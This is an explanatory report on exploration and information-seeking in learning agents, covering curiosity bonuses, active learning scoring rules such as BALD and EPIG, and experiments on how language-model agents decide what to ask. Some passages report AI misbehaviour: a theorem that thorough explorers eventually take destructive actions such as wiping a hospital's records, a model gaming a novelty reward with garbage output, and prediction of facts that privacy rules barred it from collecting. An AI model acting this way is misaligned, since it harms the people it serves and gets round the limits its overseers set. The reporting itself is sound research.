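Much reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. This is true of an Atari game, which the agent can restart, but not of a robot near a cliff. Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to a thorough explorer when mistakes can be permanent.

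Their result concerns asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward in any computable environment eventually approaches the best achievable from wherever they have ended up. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it is satisfied even by an agent at the bottom of an inescapable pit, where no other behaviour would do better.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible once the agent has permanently lost any recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. The word "incapacitated" fits because an autopilot that has no way of crashing a plane probably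 has no way of flying it either.

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only finitely many times, although it keeps getting the opportunity. There is another computable environment that would have looked exactly the same so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward for ever.
2. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can't ignore that possibility indefinitely. So it tries the sequence again, and by the same reasoning it does so infinitely often.
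3. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

If ε is 1%, for example, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The theorem doesn't specify how quickly the tries come, so it doesn't show when a particular agent will come to harm. It also applies to events other than the agent's destruction, so an agent that keeps having opportunities to wipe a hospital's records will eventually do so.

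Cohen and colleagues say that the three most interesting asymptotically optimal agents known at the time meet this fate even without the assumption about near-maximal reward. One of them is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as getting "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". Inq explores in the same way as an information-seeking agent, and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. This is consistent with Orseau and colleagues' result about traps, because an agent can deliberately avoid a trap only if it already suspects that the trap is there, and to guarantee asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, it has to keep testing its suspicions.

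AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tested it, even though it bothered him that he might be missing out. Value-of-information reasoning can justify that choice, because the test would probably have done him enormous harm.

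"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be especially good at the task, but it must avoid the dangers that make exploring risky.

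### Curiosity in training language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried similar bonuses when training language models to reason. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration is hard here because only the final answer is marked right or wrong, so the model has to produce a complete correct solution before it can learn anything. Training also tends to make the model's answers more alike, which reduces its chances of finding a new approach.

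The older bonuses don't transfer easily to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) observes that counting doesn't suit such a large range of possible outputs, and that prediction error and RND need extra networks. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried counting by sorting answers into cells by content, and found that most answers landed in the same few cells.

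They had more success with a bonus for answers that the model itself considered unlikely:

B = −(1/T) × Σₜ log π(oₜ | question and earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the probability that the model gave to each one. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, so that a strange wrong answer could never earn more than a correct one. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 48.2% without the bonus. The results with it depended on whether its weight fell during training:

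| Weight of the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls steadily | 48.7% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

A model always assigns low probability to some answers, so this bonus doesn't run out by itself and the designers have to phase it out. Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus based on disagreement between several estimates of how well an answer would do. That bonus shrank without a schedule as the estimates came to agree during training. With 16 estimates, it raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6% under a different training algorithm.

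Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, used an RND bonus. When they rewarded novelty in all answers, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by producing novel garbage. They therefore gave the bonus only to correct answers. That still didn't help when they applied it directly to the model they wanted to improve. They then trained a separate explorer with the bonus and taught a second model, the student, using only short, correct solutions from the explorer. The student never received a novelty reward. These are the average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

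| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 43.42% |
| Ordinary training | 45.63% |
| Ordinary training with four times as many steps | 47.28% |
| Novelty bonus applied directly | 45.08% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.93% |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.81% |

Applying the bonus directly also made the model slightly worse than at the start on tests of general abilities. The mathematics reward did not measure these abilities, so it could not correct the decline. The two studies used different models and bonuses, but in both, a constant bonus applied to the final model did not raise its accuracy. Novelty bonuses helped when the designers removed them in time or did not apply them to the model they meant to use.

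These bonuses reward variety in a model's own answers. The model doesn't collect any new data about the outside world, so the growing use of these bonuses is little evidence that language models will come to seek more of it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the RND error for the opposite purpose, as a penalty when choosing among a model's answers. The penalty steers the choice away from unfamiliar answers that a flawed reward might overrate.

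The link to data gathering is closer for agents that act over many steps and observe the results. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses information gain to penalize such agents for observations that add nothing to what they know about the state of their environment. This penalty gives an agent a reason to look somewhere new instead of looking at the same thing twice.

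## Active learning and the choice of the next data point

In active learning, a learner chooses which data points someone will label or measure next. Researchers developed it to save money, because unlabelled data is often plentiful while labels take an expert's time. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) gives an average price of $6.40 for accurately segmenting one image, which means marking out what each part of it shows.

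Suppose a company has sensor records from 10,000 pumps, but only an engineer's inspection can establish whether a pump is faulty. The usual form of active learning treats these records as a pool and repeats a loop:

1. The engineer inspects a few pumps, often picked at random, and the company trains a model on the results.
2. A scoring rule gives every uninspected pump a number for how useful its label would be.
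3. The engineer inspects the pumps with the highest scores.
4. The company retrains the model on all the labels so far, then returns to step 2 or stops.

An active learner has to estimate a label's worth before anyone pays for it, whereas the selection loop in a training pipeline measures a source's worth after acquiring it. Most research on active learning therefore concerns the rule for scoring unlabeled data points.

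### Three scoring rules

Uncertainty sampling picks the points whose labels the model is least sure of. One version scores a point x by the uncertainty, in bits, of its predicted label y:

H[p(y | x)] = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x), summed over the possible labels.

Another version, margin sampling, picks the points where the probabilities of the two most likely labels are closest. Both are easy to compute, but they have the same weakness as a curiosity bonus for surprise, because they favour points whose labels stay random however much the model learns.

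BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, subtracts this randomness:

BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ[H[p(y | x, θ)]].

θ stands for the model's unknown parameters, and the subtracted term is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if θ were known. The difference is the expected information gain about θ. It is large when several plausible values of θ give confident but conflicting predictions of the label.

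However, most people who use a model care about its predictions and not its parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, therefore propose the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

EPIG(x) = E_{x\*}[H[p(y\* | x\*)] − E_y[H[p(y\* | x\*, x, y)]]].

In this formula, x\* is a random input from among those the model will have to make predictions about, and y\* is its label.

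Suppose the company needs predictions only for its customers' pumps, which all come from one production batch. Either the whole batch is faulty (credence 0.3) or the whole batch is sound. The engineer never makes mistakes and has time to inspect one of three pumps. The first is from the batch. The second is a prototype that no customer owns, and it is equally likely to be faulty or sound. The third has a loose wire, so its fault comes and goes at random and is present half the time.

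| Pump | Uncertainty of the label | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose wire | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Prototype | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| From the batch | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the batch pump last. BALD excludes the pump with the loose wire but picks the prototype, even though the prototype's condition doesn't affect any prediction the company needs. EPIG picks the batch pump. If 1% of customers' pumps were copies of the prototype and shared its condition, the EPIG score for inspecting the prototype would be 0.01 bits, compared with 0.87 for the batch pump.

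BALD tends to favour unusual points because the model has already learned a lot about the usual ones from existing labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that this can go to an extreme. In their example, a model has to predict a smooth curve between 0 and 1, but takes M noisy measurements at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the measurements get so far apart that each adds about half a bit of new information about the curve as a whole. The total information about the curve therefore grows without limit, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

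The same problem appeared in their experiments. BALD's accuracy fell as the pool of artificial data points grew, because a larger pool contains more outliers. With 100,000 points in the pool, BALD did much worse than random selection. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat BALD by more there than in two tests where all ten digits mattered.

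EPIG is also closer to the value of information in Good's theorem, because it equals the value of a label to a forecaster whose predictions on the target inputs are scored with the logarithmic rule. But a label with a positive EPIG can still have no value for a decision, as with a reading from the 60% pump sensor.

### Designing experiments and choosing tests

These rules are special cases of Bayesian experimental design, in which an experimenter chooses the experiment x with the highest expected utility, averaged over its possible results y and the unknown quantity ψ. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about ψ:

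EIG(x) = H[p(ψ)] − E_y[H[p(ψ | x, y)]] = H[p(y | x)] − E_ψ[H[p(y | x, ψ)]].

If ψ is the model's parameters, this expected information gain is BALD, and if ψ is the label of a random target input, it is EPIG. An experimenter who cares about a particular decision can replace information gain with the utility of the best option after seeing the result, as in Good's calculation.

In active feature acquisition, the system gathers facts about one case instead of labels for many. For example, a doctor who suspects a bowel disease has to decide which test to order next. A common rule picks the test with the highest expected information gain about the diagnosis, given the results so far. Other methods plan several tests ahead to find tests that are useful only in combination.

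Most of these methods need many past cases with known diagnoses. In *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation*, Perets, Vainberg and colleagues (2026) instead ask a language model how each measurement differs between patients with and without a condition, and which measurements vary together. A conventional algorithm then uses the answers to choose which measurements to take. In tests on patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the language model needed many more measurements to reach the same accuracy when it had the same information but chose them itself. Its knowledge of which measurements are relevant to a diagnosis was therefore not enough for it to collect them efficiently.

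### Language models that choose questions

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply Bayesian experimental design to a language model that asks questions. In the game 20 Questions, their method works as follows:

1. The model lists varied guesses at the answer, and the method removes those that conflict with earlier replies.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, the method estimates the expected information gain from the probabilities that the model gives to each reply.
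4. The model asks the question with the highest estimate, and the method adds the reply to the record.

They illustrate the calculation with a game in which the model already knows that the answer is a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty of the reply | Uncertainty if the answer were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
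| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question about metal is a poor one because even somebody who knew the man's identity would find the reply hard to predict. Uncertainty sampling would still rate it almost as highly as the question about Europe.

Across six language models and three sets of 100 targets, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. The results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, show which parts of the method mattered:

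| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Full method, but the model picks the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Full method, but without removing inconsistent guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

On animals and things, calculating information gain from inconsistent guesses gave worse results than not calculating it. An expected information gain is only as accurate as the credences used to calculate it, and GPT-4o often failed to take earlier replies into account. Newer models may need less help with this.

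The method also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users, each of whom answered five multiple-choice questions. In both tests, the designers set how many questions the model could ask and who would answer them.

### How many labels it saves

Some recent comparisons find that active learning needs substantially fewer labels than random selection. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) tested ten selection rules on 20 tabular datasets, with at most 100 labels each. A version of EPIG matched the final accuracy of random selection with a median of 63% of the labels, and margin sampling did so with 78%. A much simpler rule, which labelled the points nearest to the targets the model was least sure of, needed 61%. For roughly the first 50 labels, though, a rule that spread its choices widely beat both the EPIG version and the nearest-point rule, probably because the model's predictions were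 still too poor to guide the selection.

The savings can be similar when one language model writes training examples for another. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples than the best selection methods to reach the same performance, so the best methods saved a quarter to a half of the data.

With images, the benefit looks smaller. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that active learning improved average accuracy by only 1–4% over random selection. Training on altered copies of the labelled images, or starting from a model already trained on other images, improved it by up to 60%. Active learning still helped a little when combined with these methods. When accuracy is rising slowly, even a small gain can save many labels. But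 the learner has to retrain after every batch, which in one of the paper's tests meant training 20 models instead of one.

Results conflict most for preference data, which record the better of two answers from a language model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs trained a better model than 60,000 random ones. The successful rules paired an answer that was probably very good with one that was probably much worse, which gave a clear training signal, rather than simply picking the most informative comparisons. A rule that picked the most uncertain comparisons improved average benchmark scores by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.127 for the best of the new rules.

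Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection had almost no advantage over random selection in how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent severe losses of general ability in one small model. Both studies tested rules that favoured pairs with a large gap in estimated quality, so their results may differ because they used different pools of answers. Melikidze and colleagues drew answers from 30 models of very different sizes, while Oh, Lee and colleagues used only answers from the model they were training, which gave the rule less to choose from.

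Older comparisons are just as mixed. Gonsior and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which random selection beat most active learning strategies in 89% of experiments. They argue that results depend on so many details, such as the batch size and the type of model, that studies often agree only by chance. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), even the reported performance of random selection, the baseline, varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. Savings of a quarter or more are possible, but a developer can't count on them before trying the method.

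### When to stop labelling

*How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) weighs the benefit of labels against their price in a simulated market. Its algorithm buys labels only while money remains and the model's loss is above a target, and it keeps a label only if the seller's price per unit of improvement is acceptable.

More often, researchers stop labelling when an indirect sign suggests that new labels no longer help. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) lists several such signs, including small improvements on validation data and predictions that no longer change. *Hitting the Target* (2021) compares 13 stopping criteria on nine datasets and finds that the best choice depends on the price of labels, the lifetime of the model and the cost of its mistakes. When the criterion was stable predictions, labelling reliably stopped near the point where accuracy levelled off.

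Few projects use such criteria. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed specialists in language processing and collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. In 39% of them, labelling stopped when the budget ran out, and in 30% it stopped after a test on held-out data. Only 12% used an algorithmic stopping criterion. The others may lose little by not using one. In Frey's experiments, the highest expected information gain in each round fell from about 0.14 bits to 0.003, but stopping when it reached a chosen threshold was hardly better than always stopping at the same fraction of the budget.

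Researchers who screen scientific papers face a similar choice. An active learner shows them the papers most likely to be relevant, and they stop after a long run of irrelevant ones. *Smartphone- and Tablet-Based Tools to Assess Cognition* describes stopping after 100 irrelevant papers in a row and notes that other reviews have used cutoffs from 20 to 500. If 1% of a large set of remaining papers were relevant and the ranking no longer helped, there would be a 37% chance that the next 100 papers were all irrelevant, and a less than 1% chance that the next 500 were.

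### The pool, the query channel and the budget

The scoring rule only ranks candidates. The data an active learner can collect also depends on the pool of candidates, the channel that answers its queries (such as an engineer's inspections), and the query budget. In the ordinary active learning loop, people set all three.

Active learning can therefore reduce data collection without changing what the learner values. A better scoring rule means fewer inspections if the company stops once its model is accurate enough. If the company always spends its whole budget, the rule changes which pumps the engineer inspects but not how many, even when the last inspections are worth almost nothing.

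A company that weighs accuracy against cost falls between these cases. Suppose loss follows the curve E + B × D^(−β), and active learning needs only 63% as many labels to reach any given loss. The number of labels that minimises total cost is then 0.63^(β/(1+β)) times the previous number. If β is 0.28, the company should buy only about 10% fewer labels, rather than 37% fewer, because at any given loss an extra label now reduces the loss by more. Like the option to stop early, active learning can also increase the total number of labels bought, by making a project worthwhile that would otherwise not have started.

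The rule also can't detect whether a candidate belongs in the pool. If somebody adds customers' private repair logs, EPIG will rank them like any other record, by how much they improve the predictions. Keeping such records out of the pool limits what the system collects, but the system may still be able to infer some of what they contain. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that when privacy concerns prevent anyone from labelling the target inputs, EPIG can select the permitted inputs that reveal the most about them. The system can then get better at predicting facts it wasn't allowed to collect, using only permitted data.

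### When the learner can propose new sources

Some active learners generate their own queries instead of choosing from a fixed pool. In BED-LLM, the language model writes candidate questions, and Choudhury and colleagues note that the same method could choose web searches, documents to retrieve or calls to other software. The pool is then whatever the model can think of, so limiting what it collects depends more on the query channel and the budget. Even an inventive model has a narrow scope if it can only ask one user multiple-choice questions, but an unrestricted search tool would remove that limit.

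The best points in a fixed pool eventually run out, but a learner that can add to the pool from new sources may keep finding candidates with high scores. A rule that stops collection when the highest score is low might then never take effect.

Whether this happens depends on what the score measures. If the targets are fixed and the learner updates correctly, its total gain under EPIG can't exceed its initial uncertainty about those targets, so it can never gain more than 0.88 bits about the customers' pumps. BALD has no such limit if each source brings its own unknown parameters, as an endless supply of new prototypes would. A learner that uses EPIG would keep finding useful data indefinitely only if people kept giving it new things to predict.

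## How well language-model agents judge what they need to know

If capable learners approximately maximise expected utility, they should seek information according to its value to them. BED-LLM brings a language model closer to this by calculating the information gain of each question, but most language-model agents judge for themselves what to find out and when to stop. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how well they do this.

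### Facts that change the plan and facts that don't

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested agents on Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent gets a short request and some records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows a few facts about the day that the records leave out. The agent can question the operator, run a solver (software that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem) and submit a plan. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent gets no useful answer if it asks "any other constraints?"

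The solver can also compute what each hidden fact is worth. Let ℓ be the loss of a plan x, which is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret of a hidden fact h is

Δ(h) = minₓ max{ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h)}.

This is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether h holds. Regret differs from the value of information because it measures the worst case and doesn't depend on how likely h is. But both are zero for the same facts. If the regret is zero, one plan is best whether or not h holds, so learning h can't improve the decision.

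A fact can greatly affect the outcome and still be worthless in this sense. In one task, a factory blends candy, and its records contain old prices for two ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose lowers the highest possible profit from $5,110 to $2,800 and also changes the best blend.

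To test whether agents can tell the difference, Tang and colleagues added matched controls called twins. A twin has the same form as a useful fact but concerns a different object and leaves the best plan unchanged. For example, in a task with two vehicles, the useful fact is that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00, and its twin is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Only vehicle 1's deadline affects the best plan. An agent that asks about everything should uncover useful facts and twins at about the same rate, while an agent that works out what its plan depends on should uncover more of the useful facts.

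These are the results for four models, with a simulated operator that could send up to 15 messages:

| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | First plans that were impossible to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

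The three models that asked questions regularly only weakly preferred useful facts. On the 17 large tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best, they showed no preference. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on those 17 and uncovered 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

The twins are a slightly unfair test, though, because a twin's regret usually depends on what the fact turned out to be, and the agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows that. If vehicle 2 might have been due back at 9:00, asking about it could have been sensible even though the true deadline changes nothing. An ideal agent would therefore uncover some twins too, so the small gap between the columns makes the models' judgement look worse than it is.

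The impossible plans are harder to excuse. When Tang and colleagues gave the models every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. The models could mostly solve the problems when given the facts, but didn't find out those facts themselves. They could ask questions without penalty up to the limit, and they were told that the first plan would count. This is very close to the free information in Good's theorem, yet the models typically stopped asking well before reaching the limit.

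### Models disagree about what is worth knowing

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, compared 11 models with publicly available weights. They gave each model a short argument about a political or social question, together with a topic to learn about, and asked whether the argument provided information worth pursuing. Each model's score was the probability it assigned to answering "Yes". Pairing each of the 142 arguments with each of the 71 topics produced 10,082 scores per model.

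Correlations between pairs of models were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. All the models gave high scores to one argument about multi-party systems when the topic was whether to adopt such a system. When the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, three models still scored the same argument at 0.97 or more, while three others scored it at or near zero.

These differences add up over a conversation. In a simulated interview, each model repeatedly scored seven views that the interviewee might hold, and the program asked about the highest-scoring one. Four of the seven usually continued the current topic, and the rest came from other topics. After 100 questions, a small Phi model had covered 23.4 topics on average, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had covered 44.7, and random selection had covered 32.9. The selection rule was the same for every model, so replacing one model with another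 could considerably change how widely an agent explores, even if the developer didn't intend it.

De Lima and Yang's experiment doesn't end in a decision, so there is no correct value to compare the models' scores with, and models could reasonably disagree. But any sensible measure should give a low value to information the agent already has. The Qwen model did this only when the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable. With that sentence in the prompt, showing the model what it had already learned cut its average score for near-copies of confirmed views from 0.82 to 0.26. Without it, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. A version of Qwen half the size didn't lower its score even with the sentence.

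### Too little and too much

An agent also has to decide how much to gather. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, studied this with 67 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Before each task begins, somebody has to decide which of seven information tools the agent will have, such as a tool for looking up an order. If A is the set of tools acquired, the payoff is

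U(A) = 1 − λ × (total cost of A) if A contains every tool the task needs,

and −λ × (total cost of A) otherwise. In the main tests λ was 0.12 and the average tool cost 1.

Feng and colleagues told a model called qwen-plus the task, the tools, their costs and the value of λ, and let it choose. It picked a sufficient set in only 39% of tasks when all tools cost the same, and in 31% when costs varied. The other results come from rules that choose the tools for it:

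| Who or what chooses the tools | Payoff, equal costs | Payoff, varied costs |
|---|---|---|
| qwen-plus | 0.024 | −0.121 |
| Nobody: the agent gets all seven | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| A trained stopping rule | 0.400 | 0.331 |
| The best stopping point in hindsight | 0.513 | 0.450 |

The model would have done better by taking every tool. With equal costs, its payoff implies that it took about three tools per task, but the tasks needed 3.7 on average. It therefore took most of the tools it needed but often got no benefit from them, because an incomplete set is worth nothing. This is an extreme case of increasing returns to information.

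Qwen-plus judged individual tools much better than it chose a set of them. The trained stopping rule relied on the model's relevance scores. It went down the model's ranking and estimated at each step whether adding more tools would be worth the cost. A simpler rule treated the scores as probabilities and took every tool whose score exceeded λ times its cost. This rule made the opposite mistake, gathering too much rather than too little. It took between 5.3 and 6.4 of the seven tools, which was almost always enough but included many that weren't needed.

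*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of agents gathering too much information. Its method, VHD-Play, starts with a mathematical problem whose solution is known, and a language model turns the problem into a simulated job with tools and hidden information. One type of job is a version of Weitzman's search problem, in which the agent pays to inspect options before claiming one.

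In the example they give, there were 14 options. The starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found its eventual choice after two cheap inspections. It then decided to "scout a few more to ensure I'm not missing a better option", and ended up inspecting all 14. After further training, the model stopped after eight and chose the same option:

| | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Options inspected | 14 | 8 |
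| Cost of inspections | 134 | 27 |
| Value of the chosen option | 93.29 | 93.29 |
| Net result | −40.71 | 66.29 |

The six options that the trained model skipped cost 107 to inspect, which is more than the chosen option was worth.

The same starting model also made the opposite mistake. When it had to stock a shelf over seven periods on a limited budget, it wrote that it needed to check the items' true profits, but checked only four of the eight before it started buying. It later found that it couldn't afford an item that had become very valuable. The trained model checked all eight before buying anything and achieved the best possible result. Shen and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, not as estimates of how often each mistake happens.

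So these models don't consistently err toward gathering too much information or too little. Which mistake does more harm depends on how hard the information is to get and on what happens when something is missing. When Feng and colleagues ran qwen-plus on the shop tasks with different sets of tools, it succeeded in 67% of tasks with exactly the tools it needed and in 24% when one was missing. With all seven tools it succeeded in 58%, not detectably different from 67%. When data is easy to get and missing data does a lot of harm, as in the shop, a designer who has to tolerate some mistakes should prefer an agent that gathers too much. That preference could increase the data agents collect even if the agents have no general tendency to collect more.

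### Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, leave less to the model's own judgement by calculating the value of each question before the agent asks it. The agent follows these steps:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want, or to each possible answer to the problem.
2. For each candidate question, it estimates how likely each reply is.
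3. It estimates how each reply would change its probabilities, and how good its best action would then be.
4. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

The net value is the question's value of information, as in Good's theorem, minus a penalty for the user's effort. BED-LLM would rank two questions with the same information gain equally, whereas this method ranks higher the one more likely to improve the final action.

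Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking whenever the model was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each condition. Telling the model to ask when necessary did worse than the more structured methods. The method also asked more questions when the stakes were higher. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal, and the agent kept asking about a patient for several rounds after the confidence-threshold rule had stopped.

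The results were less good when questions were expensive. These are Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores on a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis:

| Price of a question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At a price of 0.20, the best alternative was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it shouldn't do worse than an agent that never asks. The method also looks only one question ahead, which would tend to make it stop asking too early. Most likely, the model overestimated how much the replies would help. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the rewards were larger.

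As with BED-LLM, the calculation is only as good as the model's probabilities. Someone must also decide how large a penalty to put on asking a question. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, so asking about a user's medical history is penalized no more than asking about a preferred airline. They note that real systems would also need privacy safeguards.

### What training changes

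VHD-Play rewarded the model only for how well each job turned out. Nothing rewarded it for looking or for stopping, so any improvement in how it gathered information came from the usefulness of that information. Shen and colleagues trained it on 2,200 simulated jobs involving inventory, delivery routes and negotiation. They then tested it on new jobs, including types it hadn't trained on, with a score of 1 for the best result possible with full information. These are averages over five types of problem:

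| How the model meets the problem | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete problem in writing | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Step-by-step job, all parameters shown | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Step-by-step job, parameters hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Showing the starting model everything it might have looked up raised its score by only 0.027, because its main difficulty was acting sensibly over many steps. After training, the same help raised its score by 0.060, even though the model had become better at finding the parameters for itself. Improving an agent's ability to act can therefore increase its incentive to gather data, because the agent can make better use of what it learns.

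This differs from Ask2Decide, where full information removed most of the loss. There, the agent could use a solver and submit a whole plan at once, so the hard part was getting the facts.

The example with 14 options makes training look more effective than it was for that kind of search. Across 100 jobs of the same type, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. In a related task, where the agent saw options one at a time and couldn't go back to an earlier one, the average rose from 0.350 to 0.767. Both tasks score the agent against a choice made in hindsight, so even an ideal agent would score below 1. All these results come from a single training run.

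Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained small models specifically to decide when to stop. In their medical test, a model with 3 billion parameters read a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient. After each reply, it decided whether there was enough information for a diagnosis. The training used matched pairs, much as Ask2Decide uses matched facts for testing:

1. Find a point where one reply raises a separate model's rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50 percentage points. The right decision here is to stop.
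2. Replace the last question and reply with a less useful exchange that leaves the rate below 30%. The right decision is now to continue.
3. Add a written explanation of each decision, and train the model on both.

Before training, the model rarely stopped, whatever the patient had said. Ordinary training on examples of stopping and continuing taught it to stop more often as conversations got longer, apparently regardless of their content. After training on the matched pairs, it became much more likely to stop when the decisive fact appeared. On 102 conversations, half with the decisive fact and half without, the model decided correctly 57% of the time before training and 85% after training on pairs without explanations. Adding explanations lowered this to 66%, but the full method did best when the model had to follow whole conversations.

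The amount an agent collects can be a misleading measure of its judgment, because a model that stops after about the right number of questions may only have learned how long conversations usually last. On skin conditions, which the training hadn't covered, both the original model and the one with ordinary training did worse than a rule that always stops after a fixed number of questions. The model trained on pairs with explanations still beat such a rule, though by less than on familiar conditions. Adding reinforcement learning made its conversations longer, so more training doesn't always reduce how much a model collects.

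### Simulated users and small samples

Most of these experiments replaced the user with a program. Tang and colleagues measured how much this matters by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, people often just said it was wrong. In 43% of their replies, they left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator.

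With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent on 22 tasks, 49% of first plans were impossible to carry out when the operator was simulated, compared with 33% when the operator was a person. After revisions, the figures were 6% and 8%. The simulated operator made the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering. For the main comparison of models, Tang and colleagues therefore used an improved simulation, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. However, the participants weren't experts in the tasks and had notes and hints to help them, so a busy dispatcher might behave differently, for example by forgetting a deadline or losing patience after several questions.

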